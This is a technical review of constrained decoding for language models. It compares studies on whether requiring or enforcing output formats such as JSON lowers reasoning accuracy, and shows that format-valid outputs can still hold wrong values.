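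This argument is about sampling, while most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments used greedy decoding. The conclusion also holds for greedy decoding. The mask changes the output only when it would otherwise be invalid, and invalid outputs already count as wrong in the proof, so the mask can't make the result worse.

The two-token example satisfies the theorem. If `bd` is the correct answer, masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%. But the theorem applies to every valid output, including the wrong ones, and the probability of `ac` rises from 0.6% to 60%. Without the mask, 63.4% of outputs are invalid, and a format validator would detect them. With the mask, every output passes the validator, including the 60% that are wrong.

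The theorem compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt. In this example, a developer who can make several attempts would do better to sample freely and retry after each invalid output, which would return `bd` 98.4% of the time. The proof doesn't rule out masking being much less accurate than this validate-and-retry method.

Trained format following limits the size of this difference. Masking and conditioning both give every valid output at least the probability it had without a mask, so the two distributions can differ only in how they reassign the probability that the model originally gave to invalid outputs. If a model samples valid output 98% of the time without a mask, its chance of a correct answer under masking is within 2 percentage points of its chance under conditioning. At 93%, OpenAI's score before it added constrained decoding, the limit would be 7 points on average.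 At 55.7%, the average for the six open-weight models that Lee and colleagues ran without constraints, it would be 44 points. The risk of distortion is therefore greatest for models and formats with a high failure rate.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares two runs with the same prompt. In practice, a developer who turns on enforcement often starts from a prompt that asked for free text, and the developer or the provider's service then adds a description of the format. The new prompt changes the model's probabilities before any masking, and the theorem doesn't cover whether that change helps or hurts.

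Whether the reasoning is fixed also matters. If the mask covers the reasoning too, for instance because it must go into a JSON field, it can block reasoning that would have led to the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on accuracy then can't be determined in general. Suppose a model uses inequalities in 80% of its solutions, and gets 90% of those right but only 50% of the others. Without a mask, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. If the grammar rules out inequalities, as Lee and colleagues' XML grammar did, and the mask pushes the model into solutions without them every time, accuracy drops to 50%.

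That drop appears only if the solutions with inequalities count as correct, and under the theorem they wouldn't. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it is in a format the schema doesn't allow, even if it is valid JSON inside a code fence. They concede that this may seem harsh, but argue that a schema should allow every format the developer would accept, because otherwise the proof's condition fails. Under this rule, GPT-4o's code fences would have lowered its score in Galeone and colleagues' test to 0%.

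Counting unreadable answers as failures is fair for a program with a strict parser, which can't use them, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the share of strings ending with a 1 fell from 90% to 30%, yet the theorem holds there too. The prompt did not ask for five digits, so most of the model's correct unmasked strings had another length and would count as failures under the theorem. Masking therefore causes a large loss for a reader who accepts any string ending with a 1, but a gain for a program that accepts only five digits.

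The condition that the correct answer be valid can also fail without the developer noticing. An engine that blocks some valid outputs or allows only one order of fields may exclude the form in which the model would have given the correct answer.

### When the format leaves no room to reason

Besides changing the odds between valid outputs, a mask can prevent the model from writing out intermediate steps. This happens when the format allows only a short answer. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that this restriction limits which problems the model can solve.

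Their theorem covers grammars that allow a finite number of outputs, such as only "yes" and "no". A language model produces each token by passing the input once through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had shown that a threshold circuit of constant depth can simulate this pass, provided the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A threshold circuit is a network of simple units that each check whether enough of their inputs are 1, and constant depth means that the number of successive stages doesn't depend on the input's length. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

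If a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, their length is bounded, so the model makes at most a fixed number of forward passes. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, and combining a fixed number of these gives another constant-depth circuit. The model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰ under such a grammar.

Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links is probably outside this class. The answer is a single word, but known methods need more successive steps as the network grows. If a constant-depth circuit could solve the problem for networks of every size, TC⁰ would equal NL, a class that contains it, and most complexity theorists consider that very unlikely.

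Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because each token requires another pass through the model and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. For any computation by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a language model that can carry it out by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues show that this remains true under a mask if the grammar has the form

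output → reasoning answer

where the rules for `reasoning` have enough room for the steps and `answer` keeps the original format. The final answer still has a guaranteed format. CRANE's own algorithm, which a later section describes, follows this idea by turning the mask on only for the parts that need it.

The loss in the theorem comes from the lack of space for reasoning, not from masking. A model trained to reply with a bare "yes" or "no" has the same limit because it also makes a single pass before answering, even though nothing in its decoder enforces the format. The result is therefore compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which takes the reasoning as given and considers only the answer that follows it.

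The theorem has narrow practical scope. It concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't determine whether a particular model can answer a question about a network with 20 points. It also doesn't cover grammars with infinitely many outputs, which Banerjee and colleagues leave as an open question. Even a JSON schema with a single unrestricted text field allows infinitely many outputs. Nor does the theorem apply to a model that reasons in a separate, unconstrained passage before its answer, as Anthropic's models can. The positive result shows only that some suitable model exists for each computation, so a trained model with room to reason may still use it badly.

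## Does requiring or enforcing a format make models reason worse?

Either the request for a format or the mask that enforces it could lower a model's accuracy. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs three conditions: free text, a request for the format, and the same request with the mask on. The first studies did not test these conditions separately and reached opposite conclusions.

### The first reports of large losses

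In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues gave five models three reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". In Shuffled Objects, it works out where things end up after a series of swaps.

Tam and colleagues had the models answer in free text, in JSON to match a schema described in the prompt, or in an API's JSON mode. The JSON had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. They averaged the results over nine versions of each prompt. Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted the final answer from each output, so a badly formatted answer could still count as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models they tested in JSON mode.

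| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. The table mostly supports this, with two exceptions. Gemini's scores did not drop when the prompt only asked for JSON, and Llama scored higher on GSM8K in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for it. All these models are more than two years old.

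Field order explains the worst results, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Last Letter, every one of its JSON-mode outputs put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because a model writes from left to right, it generated each answer before any reasoning. JSON mode doesn't enforce field order, but enforcing a full schema with the reasoning field first would have prevented this failure.

Parsing errors explain another part of the loss. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON outputs had them, and its accuracy was 23%, compared with 87% in free text. The errors could account for most of that drop. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses in general, which is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, since it made almost none.

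Scores also depended heavily on how the request was worded. Across the nine prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on Last Letter in JSON had a standard deviation of 29 points, which is more than its average score. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 49% to 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 49% to 65% for Llama and from 23% to 87% for Claude. This removed almost all of the loss for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude, so JSON itself can't have caused it.

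Formats often helped on the four classification tasks in the same study. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose one of 49 possible diagnoses for a patient, it was right 42% of the time in free text, 60% when the prompt asked for JSON and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers.

The study also tested gpt-4o-mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs. Accuracy was 91.7% on GSM8K (94.6% in free text), 81.8% on Shuffled Objects (82.9% in free text), and 86.1% on Last Letter, three points higher than in free text. This was the study's only test of schema enforcement on an OpenAI model, and the accuracy losses were far smaller than with JSON mode.

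### The reply from .txt

On 20 November 2024, the company .txt (also known as dottxt) published *Say What You Mean*, a reply by Will Kurt. The company has a stake in the dispute because it makes its own constrained decoding engine.

Kurt's main objection was that the prompts were not equivalent. The free-text prompt specified exactly how the model should phrase its final answer. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama gave only the instruction to "use the tool". It did not describe a tool, name the fields or mention JSON, so even a person would not have known what to write.

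Kurt also examined how Tam and colleagues extracted answers, and rescored the outputs they had recorded for Llama with one free-text prompt. Measured accuracy on these same outputs was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku extracting the answers, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E".

He then ran Llama 3 8B on Last Letter himself. With nearly the same free-text prompt, accuracy was 66% without a mask and 68% with one. (He had changed the worked example in the prompt from two names to four, to match the questions.) With a new prompt that explained the JSON format and gave an example, it was 73% without a mask and 77% with one. On all three tasks, the masked version came out ahead:

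| Task | JSON prompt, no mask | JSON prompt, mask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a difference of four points is six questions. Besides imposing JSON, Kurt's schema required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which ruled out answers of the wrong length. Switching from the free-text prompt to the JSON prompt, with no mask in either case, made a bigger difference than adding the mask did.

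Kurt's results show that the collapse on Last Letter came from the set-up of the original test. His answer to whether constrained decoding hurts performance was "a clear no", but he tested only one small model on three simple tasks, which is too little to settle the general question.

### Re-runs on other models

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's experiment with slightly clearer prompts and got similar results for Llama. Castillo then tested gpt-4o-mini with zero and three worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

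| Task | Free text, no examples | Schema enforced, no examples | Free text, three examples | Schema enforced, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Last Letter | 87.3 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 95.1 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 65.9 |

On Shuffled Objects, the format lowered the score by 5 points without examples and by 27 points with them, although examples are expected to help. Castillo adjusted the prompts but could not eliminate the difference.

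The request for JSON, rather than the mask, probably caused most of the drop in accuracy, since accuracy also fell without an enforced schema. Castillo also had the model answer through function calling, with up to three retries after parsing errors. Function calling scored 79.7% without examples, ten points below the enforced schema, and 69.5% with three examples, slightly above the enforced schema.

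In early 2025, Geng and colleagues reported that constrained decoding consistently improved accuracy on the tasks they tried, including GSM8K, by up to 4%. Like Kurt, they had ties to one of the tools they tested, Guidance, which they ranked first for quality, speed and coverage.

Schall and de Melo compared 11 models in a paper for the 2025 RANLP conference and found that base models, which have had no instruction tuning, often did better with constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models often did worse. One possible reason is that base models break formats more often, so the mask prevents more errors. Instruction-tuned models have less to gain, and they have learned to explain their reasoning in a style that the mask may interrupt. Kurt's Llama model was instruction-tuned and still did slightly better, so this can't be the only factor.

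Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, criticise earlier work for its restricted test scenarios and weakly controlled comparisons. The 2026 experiments are better controlled and vary the request and the mask separately.

### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

The format tax is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a format:

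format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the format

Lee and colleagues measured it for ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). They used four tasks:

- **MATH-500** consists of 500 competition mathematics problems with open answers.
- **GPQA-Diamond** consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four choices each.
- **ZebraLogic** consists of logic puzzles in which the solver must match people to attributes from a list of clues. Lee and colleagues used 500 of them, in multiple-choice form.
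- **WritingBench** consists of open-ended writing tasks. They used 500 and had another model, gpt-5.2, judge the quality of the prose.

The prompts that asked for a format showed the model its grammar, two worked examples or both. Lee and colleagues ran each of these prompts with and without a mask. In the main comparison, they switched off the models' separate thinking phase. (Switching it on recovers most of the lost accuracy, as a later section explains.)

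The table gives the average accuracy of the six open-weight models on the three reasoning tasks.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | −4.2 points |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | −1.6 points |

On these averages, the request accounts for about 70% of the loss and the mask for the rest.

To find out which losses were larger than chance, Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions question by question. It ignores the questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times. If b questions changed from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the usual form of the test computes

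(b − c)² / (b + c)

and counts the difference as significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. Suppose that, on 500 questions, 60 answers get worse and 35 get better. The accuracy drops by 5 points and the result is 6.6, which is significant. With the same proportions on GPQA's 198 questions, 24 answers get worse and 14 get better. The result is 2.6, which is not significant, although the drop is just as large.

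Testing six models on three tasks in four formats, with the mask on and off, gives 144 comparisons with free text. The difference was significant in 76 of these, and in 72 of those 76 the formatted answers did worse than free text. On MATH-500, 41 of 48 comparisons were significant, but on GPQA only 7 of 48 were, at least partly because GPQA has so few questions.

Lee and colleagues then tested where the losses began, using the prompt with both the grammar and the examples. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the prompt alone. The mask had a significant effect in 15 and was the sole cause in only 3.

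Asking for a format may hurt reasoning by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When a model's free-text answer was right, its formatted answer was wrong about a quarter of the time, and over 40% of the time if it was far shorter or far longer than the free-text one. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled at temperature 1.0. This pattern is consistent with formats cutting reasoning short, but a correlation with length can't prove it.

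Asking for LaTeX in the prompt, with no mask, also lowered writing quality scores, from 56.7 to 49.9 for Qwen3-32B and from 51.5 to 37.8 for Qwen3-8B. The LaTeX commands themselves might have lowered the judge's scores, so Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the judge score the prose again. The losses stayed about the same size on average.

The closed models did better. When the prompt requested a format but no mask enforced it, the older gpt-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average, but the three newer models gained slightly, claude-haiku-4.5 by 1.2 points and grok-4.1-fast and gpt-5.4-nano by 2.5 each. With JSON enforced, claude-haiku-4.5 gained 1.6 points and grok-4.1-fast gained 4.3.

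The largest of these gains were on ZebraLogic. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases from each of two models, grok-4.1-fast and gpt-5.4-nano, in which only the formatted answer was right. Most of the free-text answers had gone wrong in the reasoning, so the format seems to have made the models work through the clues more reliably. A gain can also reflect a poor baseline. In free text, OLMo-3.1-32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its ZebraLogic answers, and a required reasoning field prevented that.

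Nobody outside the companies knows why the newer closed models are less affected by the format tax. The reason may be more training on structured output or better training in general. Three models are too few to show that all recent closed models are like this.

### Does the decoder matter so little?

Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for a format in the prompt causes most of the drop in accuracy and that the mask adds little. Their averages support this, but their JSON results on MATH-500 look different. The table gives each model's free-text accuracy and the points it lost.

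| Model | Free text | Loss, JSON requested | Loss, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | 11.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 90.5% | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 91.4% | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 71.7% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 81.6% | 6.6 | 11.0 |

Enforcing JSON made the loss clearly worse for four of the six models and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. On average, enforcement accounts for about 40% of the total loss. JSON is the format developers are most likely to enforce.

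The overall average is only 1.6 points partly because one model's gains from enforcement offset losses elsewhere. When asked for LaTeX on MATH-500, Nemotron-3-Nano lost 24.7 points without enforcement but only 4.2 with it. Across the other five models and all four formats, enforcement raised the average loss on MATH-500 from 5.3 to 9.4 points. For JSON on GPQA, by contrast, it raised the six models' loss only from 6.9 to 7.3 points.

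So the mask does most of its harm in mathematics. Notation may be the reason, because JSON restricts backslashes and the XML grammar bans < and >, while the LaTeX grammar suited formulas best. For the five models other than Nemotron, enforcement added 6.5 points to the loss in XML, 5.2 in JSON, 3.2 in Markdown and 1.4 in LaTeX. That order fits the notation explanation, which no experiment has tested.

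Part of the apparent harm from the mask may instead come from using the format at all. Without a mask, the open models ignored the requested format in 44% of their outputs, and in those cases they may have reasoned much as they do in free text. The mask forces them to use the format every time. If so, that part of the harm would also appear in a model trained to follow the format perfectly.

Neither explanation accounts for the results of gpt-5.4-nano. On MATH-500, it scored 88.9% in free text, and its score fell by only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML. With XML enforced, its score fell by 59.4 points to 29.5%. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field often held a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem, with no calculation. Enforcing LaTeX lowered its score by 28.7 points, while enforcing JSON raised it slightly.

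The grammar was usable, since gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained gpt-5.4-nano for structured output in JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. The mask alone lowered gpt-5.4-nano's XML score by 57 points. A developer who enforces an unusual format should measure accuracy with the mask on, even if the model does well when simply asked for that format.

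### Matched prompts and narrower schemas

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published experiments in which enforcement helped. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and, like Lee and colleagues, kept the prompt the same with and without the mask. In one layout, the model put its reasoning and answer into a JSON object, and in another, it reasoned in free text and then gave only the answer in JSON.

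They also separated two kinds of constraint that Kurt's schema had combined. A format constraint enforces the JSON structure but allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, so it allows only four-letter answers for Last Letter with four names and only whole numbers from zero upwards for GSM8K.

The table gives accuracy on Last Letter for five of the ten models, with free reasoning followed by an answer in JSON.

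| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 17.4%, which is Llama's gain in percentage points. All of that gain came from the four-letter rule. Across the ten models in this layout, the format constraint added an average of 1.6 points, most of it from Qwen3.5-2B, and the four-letter rule added another 8.3.

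In two of the paper's examples, the reasoning was already right and the rule corrected only how the answer was written. In one, Llama-style reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but the answer was miscopied as "oya". Requiring four letters changed it to "oyaa". In the other, the model found the right letters but wrote them with spaces, as "H E N E", which was counted as wrong only because the scoring was strict. The mask removed the spaces.

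When the models put their reasoning inside the JSON object, some gains were very large. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7%. But in Galeone and colleagues' test, the same model had solved 88.4% of these problems without producing any valid output. The mask made such answers readable but did not improve the model's mathematics.

The format constraint never lowered accuracy in these tests, but the design made that outcome almost certain. The models decoded greedily on GSM8K and Last Letter, and a mask can't lower a greedy decoder's score if invalid outputs already count as wrong. For example, on a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, all of Qwen3-8B's JSON outputs were readable without a mask, and its accuracy was 34.4% with and without the constraint. The experiments therefore illustrate the proof described earlier more than they test whether a mask can harm reasoning.

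In one of their smaller experiments, a mask did reduce accuracy. The prompt asked four models to classify film reviews by answering "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only these two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A second mask, which blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad", lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the scoring accepted the alternatives. The prompt was the same each time, so the mask caused the loss. A schema whose permitted values differ from the words in the prompt could have the same effect.

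Masks can also steer the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues forced some models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, this raised three models' scores by 1 to 2.5 points but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. Standard deviations were as high as 5.7 points, so these differences can't show whether such a constraint helps.

The same study confirms that the output's layout can affect accuracy far more than enforcement does. With enforcement on, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned in free text first, but 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON object. On the eight-name version, all its enforced JSON outputs could be parsed but only 2.4% were correct, so parsing failures can't explain the gap. Larger or newer models were less sensitive to layout. Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.7% with free reasoning and 93.3% inside JSON, and Qwen3-8B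 did slightly better inside JSON.

Llama's 2.0% is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. On the same task, also with reasoning inside the JSON, Tam and colleagues got 7.6% from Llama 3 8B in JSON mode, Kurt got 77% with a schema enforced and Castillo got 78%. Only the two high scores came from prompts with worked examples. Examples are the most obvious difference, though not the only one, and they don't always help. They hurt gpt-4o-mini on Shuffled Objects, and they left most of the format tax in place for Lee and colleagues. The 76-point spread shows that testing a single prompt isn't enough to determine how much a format hurts a model's performance.

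### What counts as a correct answer

Lee and colleagues found that enforcing a format lowers accuracy slightly, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it raises accuracy. Much of this disagreement comes from how they scored answers. Lee and colleagues credited a correct answer in any format, while Nguyen and colleagues credited it only if a program could extract it in the expected format.

The figures in *The Format Tax* allow a rough estimate of what the stricter rule would have done to its results. If correct answers are valid as often as wrong ones, the share of outputs that are both valid and correct is the accuracy multiplied by the share of valid outputs:

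| Condition | Correct in any format | Valid | Valid and correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% | 32% |
| Format enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% | 51% |

Under the lenient rule, enforcement is 1.6 points behind. Under the strict rule, it is about 19 points ahead, with exactly the same outputs.

A different assumption would change the estimate, but probably not which condition does better. With enforcement, only 7.8% of outputs were invalid, so at least 47.9% of all outputs must have been both valid and correct. Without enforcement, that share is at most 55.7%, the share of outputs that were valid. For the request alone to do better under the strict rule, at least 86% of its valid outputs would have to be correct, although only 57.3% of all its outputs were.

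Scoring does not explain all of the losses. The open models lost 4.2 points from the format request alone, even under the lenient rule, which does not penalize a broken format. The large drop for gpt-5.4-nano in XML would also remain under a stricter rule, unless about two thirds of its correct answers without a mask were invalid.

Even a lenient rule needs a reliable way to find the answer. Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points on MATH-500 when they extracted answers with fixed rules, but 6.6 points when gpt-5.4-nano judged whether each answer was equivalent to the right one. The fixed rules had rejected 10.5% of Markdown answers that the judge accepted, but only 3.3% of free-text answers. About a third of the apparent format tax on this task was therefore measurement error. A study that extracts answers with fixed rules, without checking them against a more flexible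 method, may overstate the harm in the same way.

The open models reached 61.5% in free text, but a program that can read only valid output can't use that text unless something converts it into the required format afterwards.

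## What can still be wrong in a valid output?

A schema fixes the field names and punctuation of an answer but usually leaves the values open. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures how much choice the mask leaves over a whole output:

free bits = Σ log₂(number of tokens in the mask at step t)

A step with only one allowed token adds no bits. In the toy run that produced `{"value":42}`, the masks allowed 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1 tokens at successive steps, for a total of about 5.6 bits. Two of those bits only settle how the punctuation splits into tokens, and the rest determine the number. Inside a free-text field, the mask allows nearly the whole vocabulary, so it accepts false sentences as well as true ones. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token in such a field adds about 17 bits, and a 20-token sentence adds about 340.

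### Errors that masking repairs and errors it can't

Chavan's study of five small models measured speed, form and content separately. The 14 tasks included writing JSON, calling functions and extracting data from a receipt. Each model ran every task without a mask, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. A content score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, XGrammar | Content, no mask | Content, XGrammar |
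|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Masking improved the content score where a model had the right value in the wrong form. Only Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote receipt prices as text. With the mask on, both wrote them as numbers, and their score on that task rose from 0 to 1.

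Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask. The schema specified a list of at least one call, so the output was valid. A developer could raise the minimum to two, but would have to know in advance how many calls each request needs.

A second call can also lack meaningful content. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The model still got full marks because Chavan's scoring checked only that it had chosen the right functions and included the required parameters.

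*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) found the same division in function calls. Its constraint corrected a miscapitalized argument name, but not an incorrect argument value of the right type.

Chavan, working alone, wrote the 14 tasks by hand. Each is worth about 7 points, so the individual failures are more informative than the averages. Qwen3-0.6B's remaining shortfall of 5.7 points comes entirely from one task, on which it scored 0.2 because it left out the email call. Chavan concludes that the remaining gap depends on model size, but one failed task is weak evidence for that.

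### Wrong answers in a valid schema

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often small models give a wrong answer in output that fits the schema. Three models from 2024, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each attempted 1,000 synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The prompt asked for JSON in one condition, and the decoder enforced a schema with a single answer field in the other.

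| Outputs | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With enforcement, a program that accepts only valid JSON would have received almost as many right answers as without it, but far more wrong ones, because it would have had no invalid outputs to reject.

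Enforcement lowered the two Qwen models' answer accuracy by 12 and 20 points, but SmolLM2-1.7B did better with it. A larger Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, dropped from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. One request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would accept.

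An exact mask can't explain this loss. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, with the same prompt, masking never makes an allowed answer less likely. The model's outputs here were all valid without a mask, so an exact mask would have had almost nothing to block. Either the engine blocked some valid ways of writing the entry, such as the model's usual field order or spacing, or the two conditions differed in some other way. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when Ray switched serving software. The calendar result is therefore weak evidence against masking in general, though it is a good reason to test a particular set-up.

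Much larger models also return valid outputs with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, published in April 2026, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs for text passages were valid, but only 48.6% had every value right. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American". Other errors were real, such as one model giving a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the correct answer was "15 to 35 years". Enforcing the schema for three models on meeting transcripts changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

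Even a low error rate per field can leave many long forms with at least one mistake. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026), GPT-5 extracted personal data into a form with 56 categories. It got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the documents had no errors. If errors were independent, about 30% of the documents (0.979⁵⁶) would have had none, so the errors cluster somewhat within documents.

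### The parse error as a warning

When an output doesn't parse, the program can retry or flag it for a person to review. If a model is more likely to break the format when it is also getting the content wrong, a parse error is a warning that the content may be wrong, and enforcing the format removes that warning. In the earlier example with `ac` and `bd`, masking turned an output the model would almost never have written into the most common one, and that output would have passed a validator.

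The warning is useful only if invalid outputs are wrong more often than valid ones. Ray's figures for the condition without enforcement make it possible to check:

| Task | Right answers among valid outputs | Right answers among invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 19.5% | 20% |
| Boolean logic | 82% | 14% |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 43% |

Across all tasks combined, a parse error did not indicate whether the answer was right, but in Boolean logic it strongly suggested that the answer was wrong. A program that discarded invalid Boolean outputs would have kept a third of the answers, and 82% of those were right. With enforcement, it would have kept every answer, but only 33% were right. In arithmetic, invalid outputs were right more often than valid ones, perhaps because the models worked through the problem outside the JSON.

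One reply to this concern is that validity was never a good test of content, and a lot of evidence supports it. In Galeone and colleagues' test, code fences made every GPT-4o output invalid, though nearly all the answers were right. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes a small model in a mobile app, also reports code fences, along with field names translated out of English, such as `palabra` for `word`. In *templar* (2026), which tested models on radiology templates, 115 of 409 outputs failed strict parsing, mostly because they were cut off.

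Some parse errors do indicate that a model is malfunctioning. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) examined outputs in which a program could find no structured object, and most of them contained endless repetition. A mask wouldn't necessarily hide this failure, since the output can still hit the length limit.

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) measured this most directly in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*. They fine-tuned two models with under a billion parameters to convert pizza orders into structured data, then tested them on 1,357 orders written by people. They classified each output as correct, wrong but readable, unreadable, or a refusal. They call the readable errors silent because the receiving program can't detect them.

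They compared several formats for the same orders, including JSON and plain words, as in `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Format | Correct | Silent error | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

With JSON, only about one in fifty of the wrong orders caused a parse error, even though there was no mask. Trained format following had already eliminated nearly all the parse errors that would have signaled a wrong order, so a mask could have removed few more. With plain words, about half of the wrong orders caused a parse error. If a mask had turned all of those into readable but wrong orders, the silent error rate would have doubled to 9.1%. Ahmed and colleagues did not run constrained decoding, so nobody knows how many of those orders a mask would have corrected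 instead.

Enforcing the format therefore hides the most errors when a model would otherwise break the format often and tends to do so when its answer is wrong. A developer can check for this by running a sample of requests without the mask and comparing the accuracy of valid and invalid outputs.

The decoder can also record how strongly the mask overrode the model. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) calculates a probability cost, which compares the token the model would have chosen freely with the one chosen under the constraint. The record has to use the probabilities from before masking, because masking can give a high probability to a token that wasn't the model's first choice. In the earlier example of a number in quotation marks, masking raised `42` from 0.36 to 0.9. A high cost can also come from a harmless tendency, such as opening with a code fence.

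### Checks on the values

Ordinary code can catch some wrong values. In an example from Goh and Mueller, a model extracts the date `2024-02-31` and the total `1530.50` from an invoice dated February 12, 2024, for $1,530.00. The date matches the pattern in Ray's calendar schema, which requires four digits, two digits and two digits, but any calendar library would reject it. Searching the invoice would show that the total doesn't appear there. Neither check would catch a real date copied from the wrong line.

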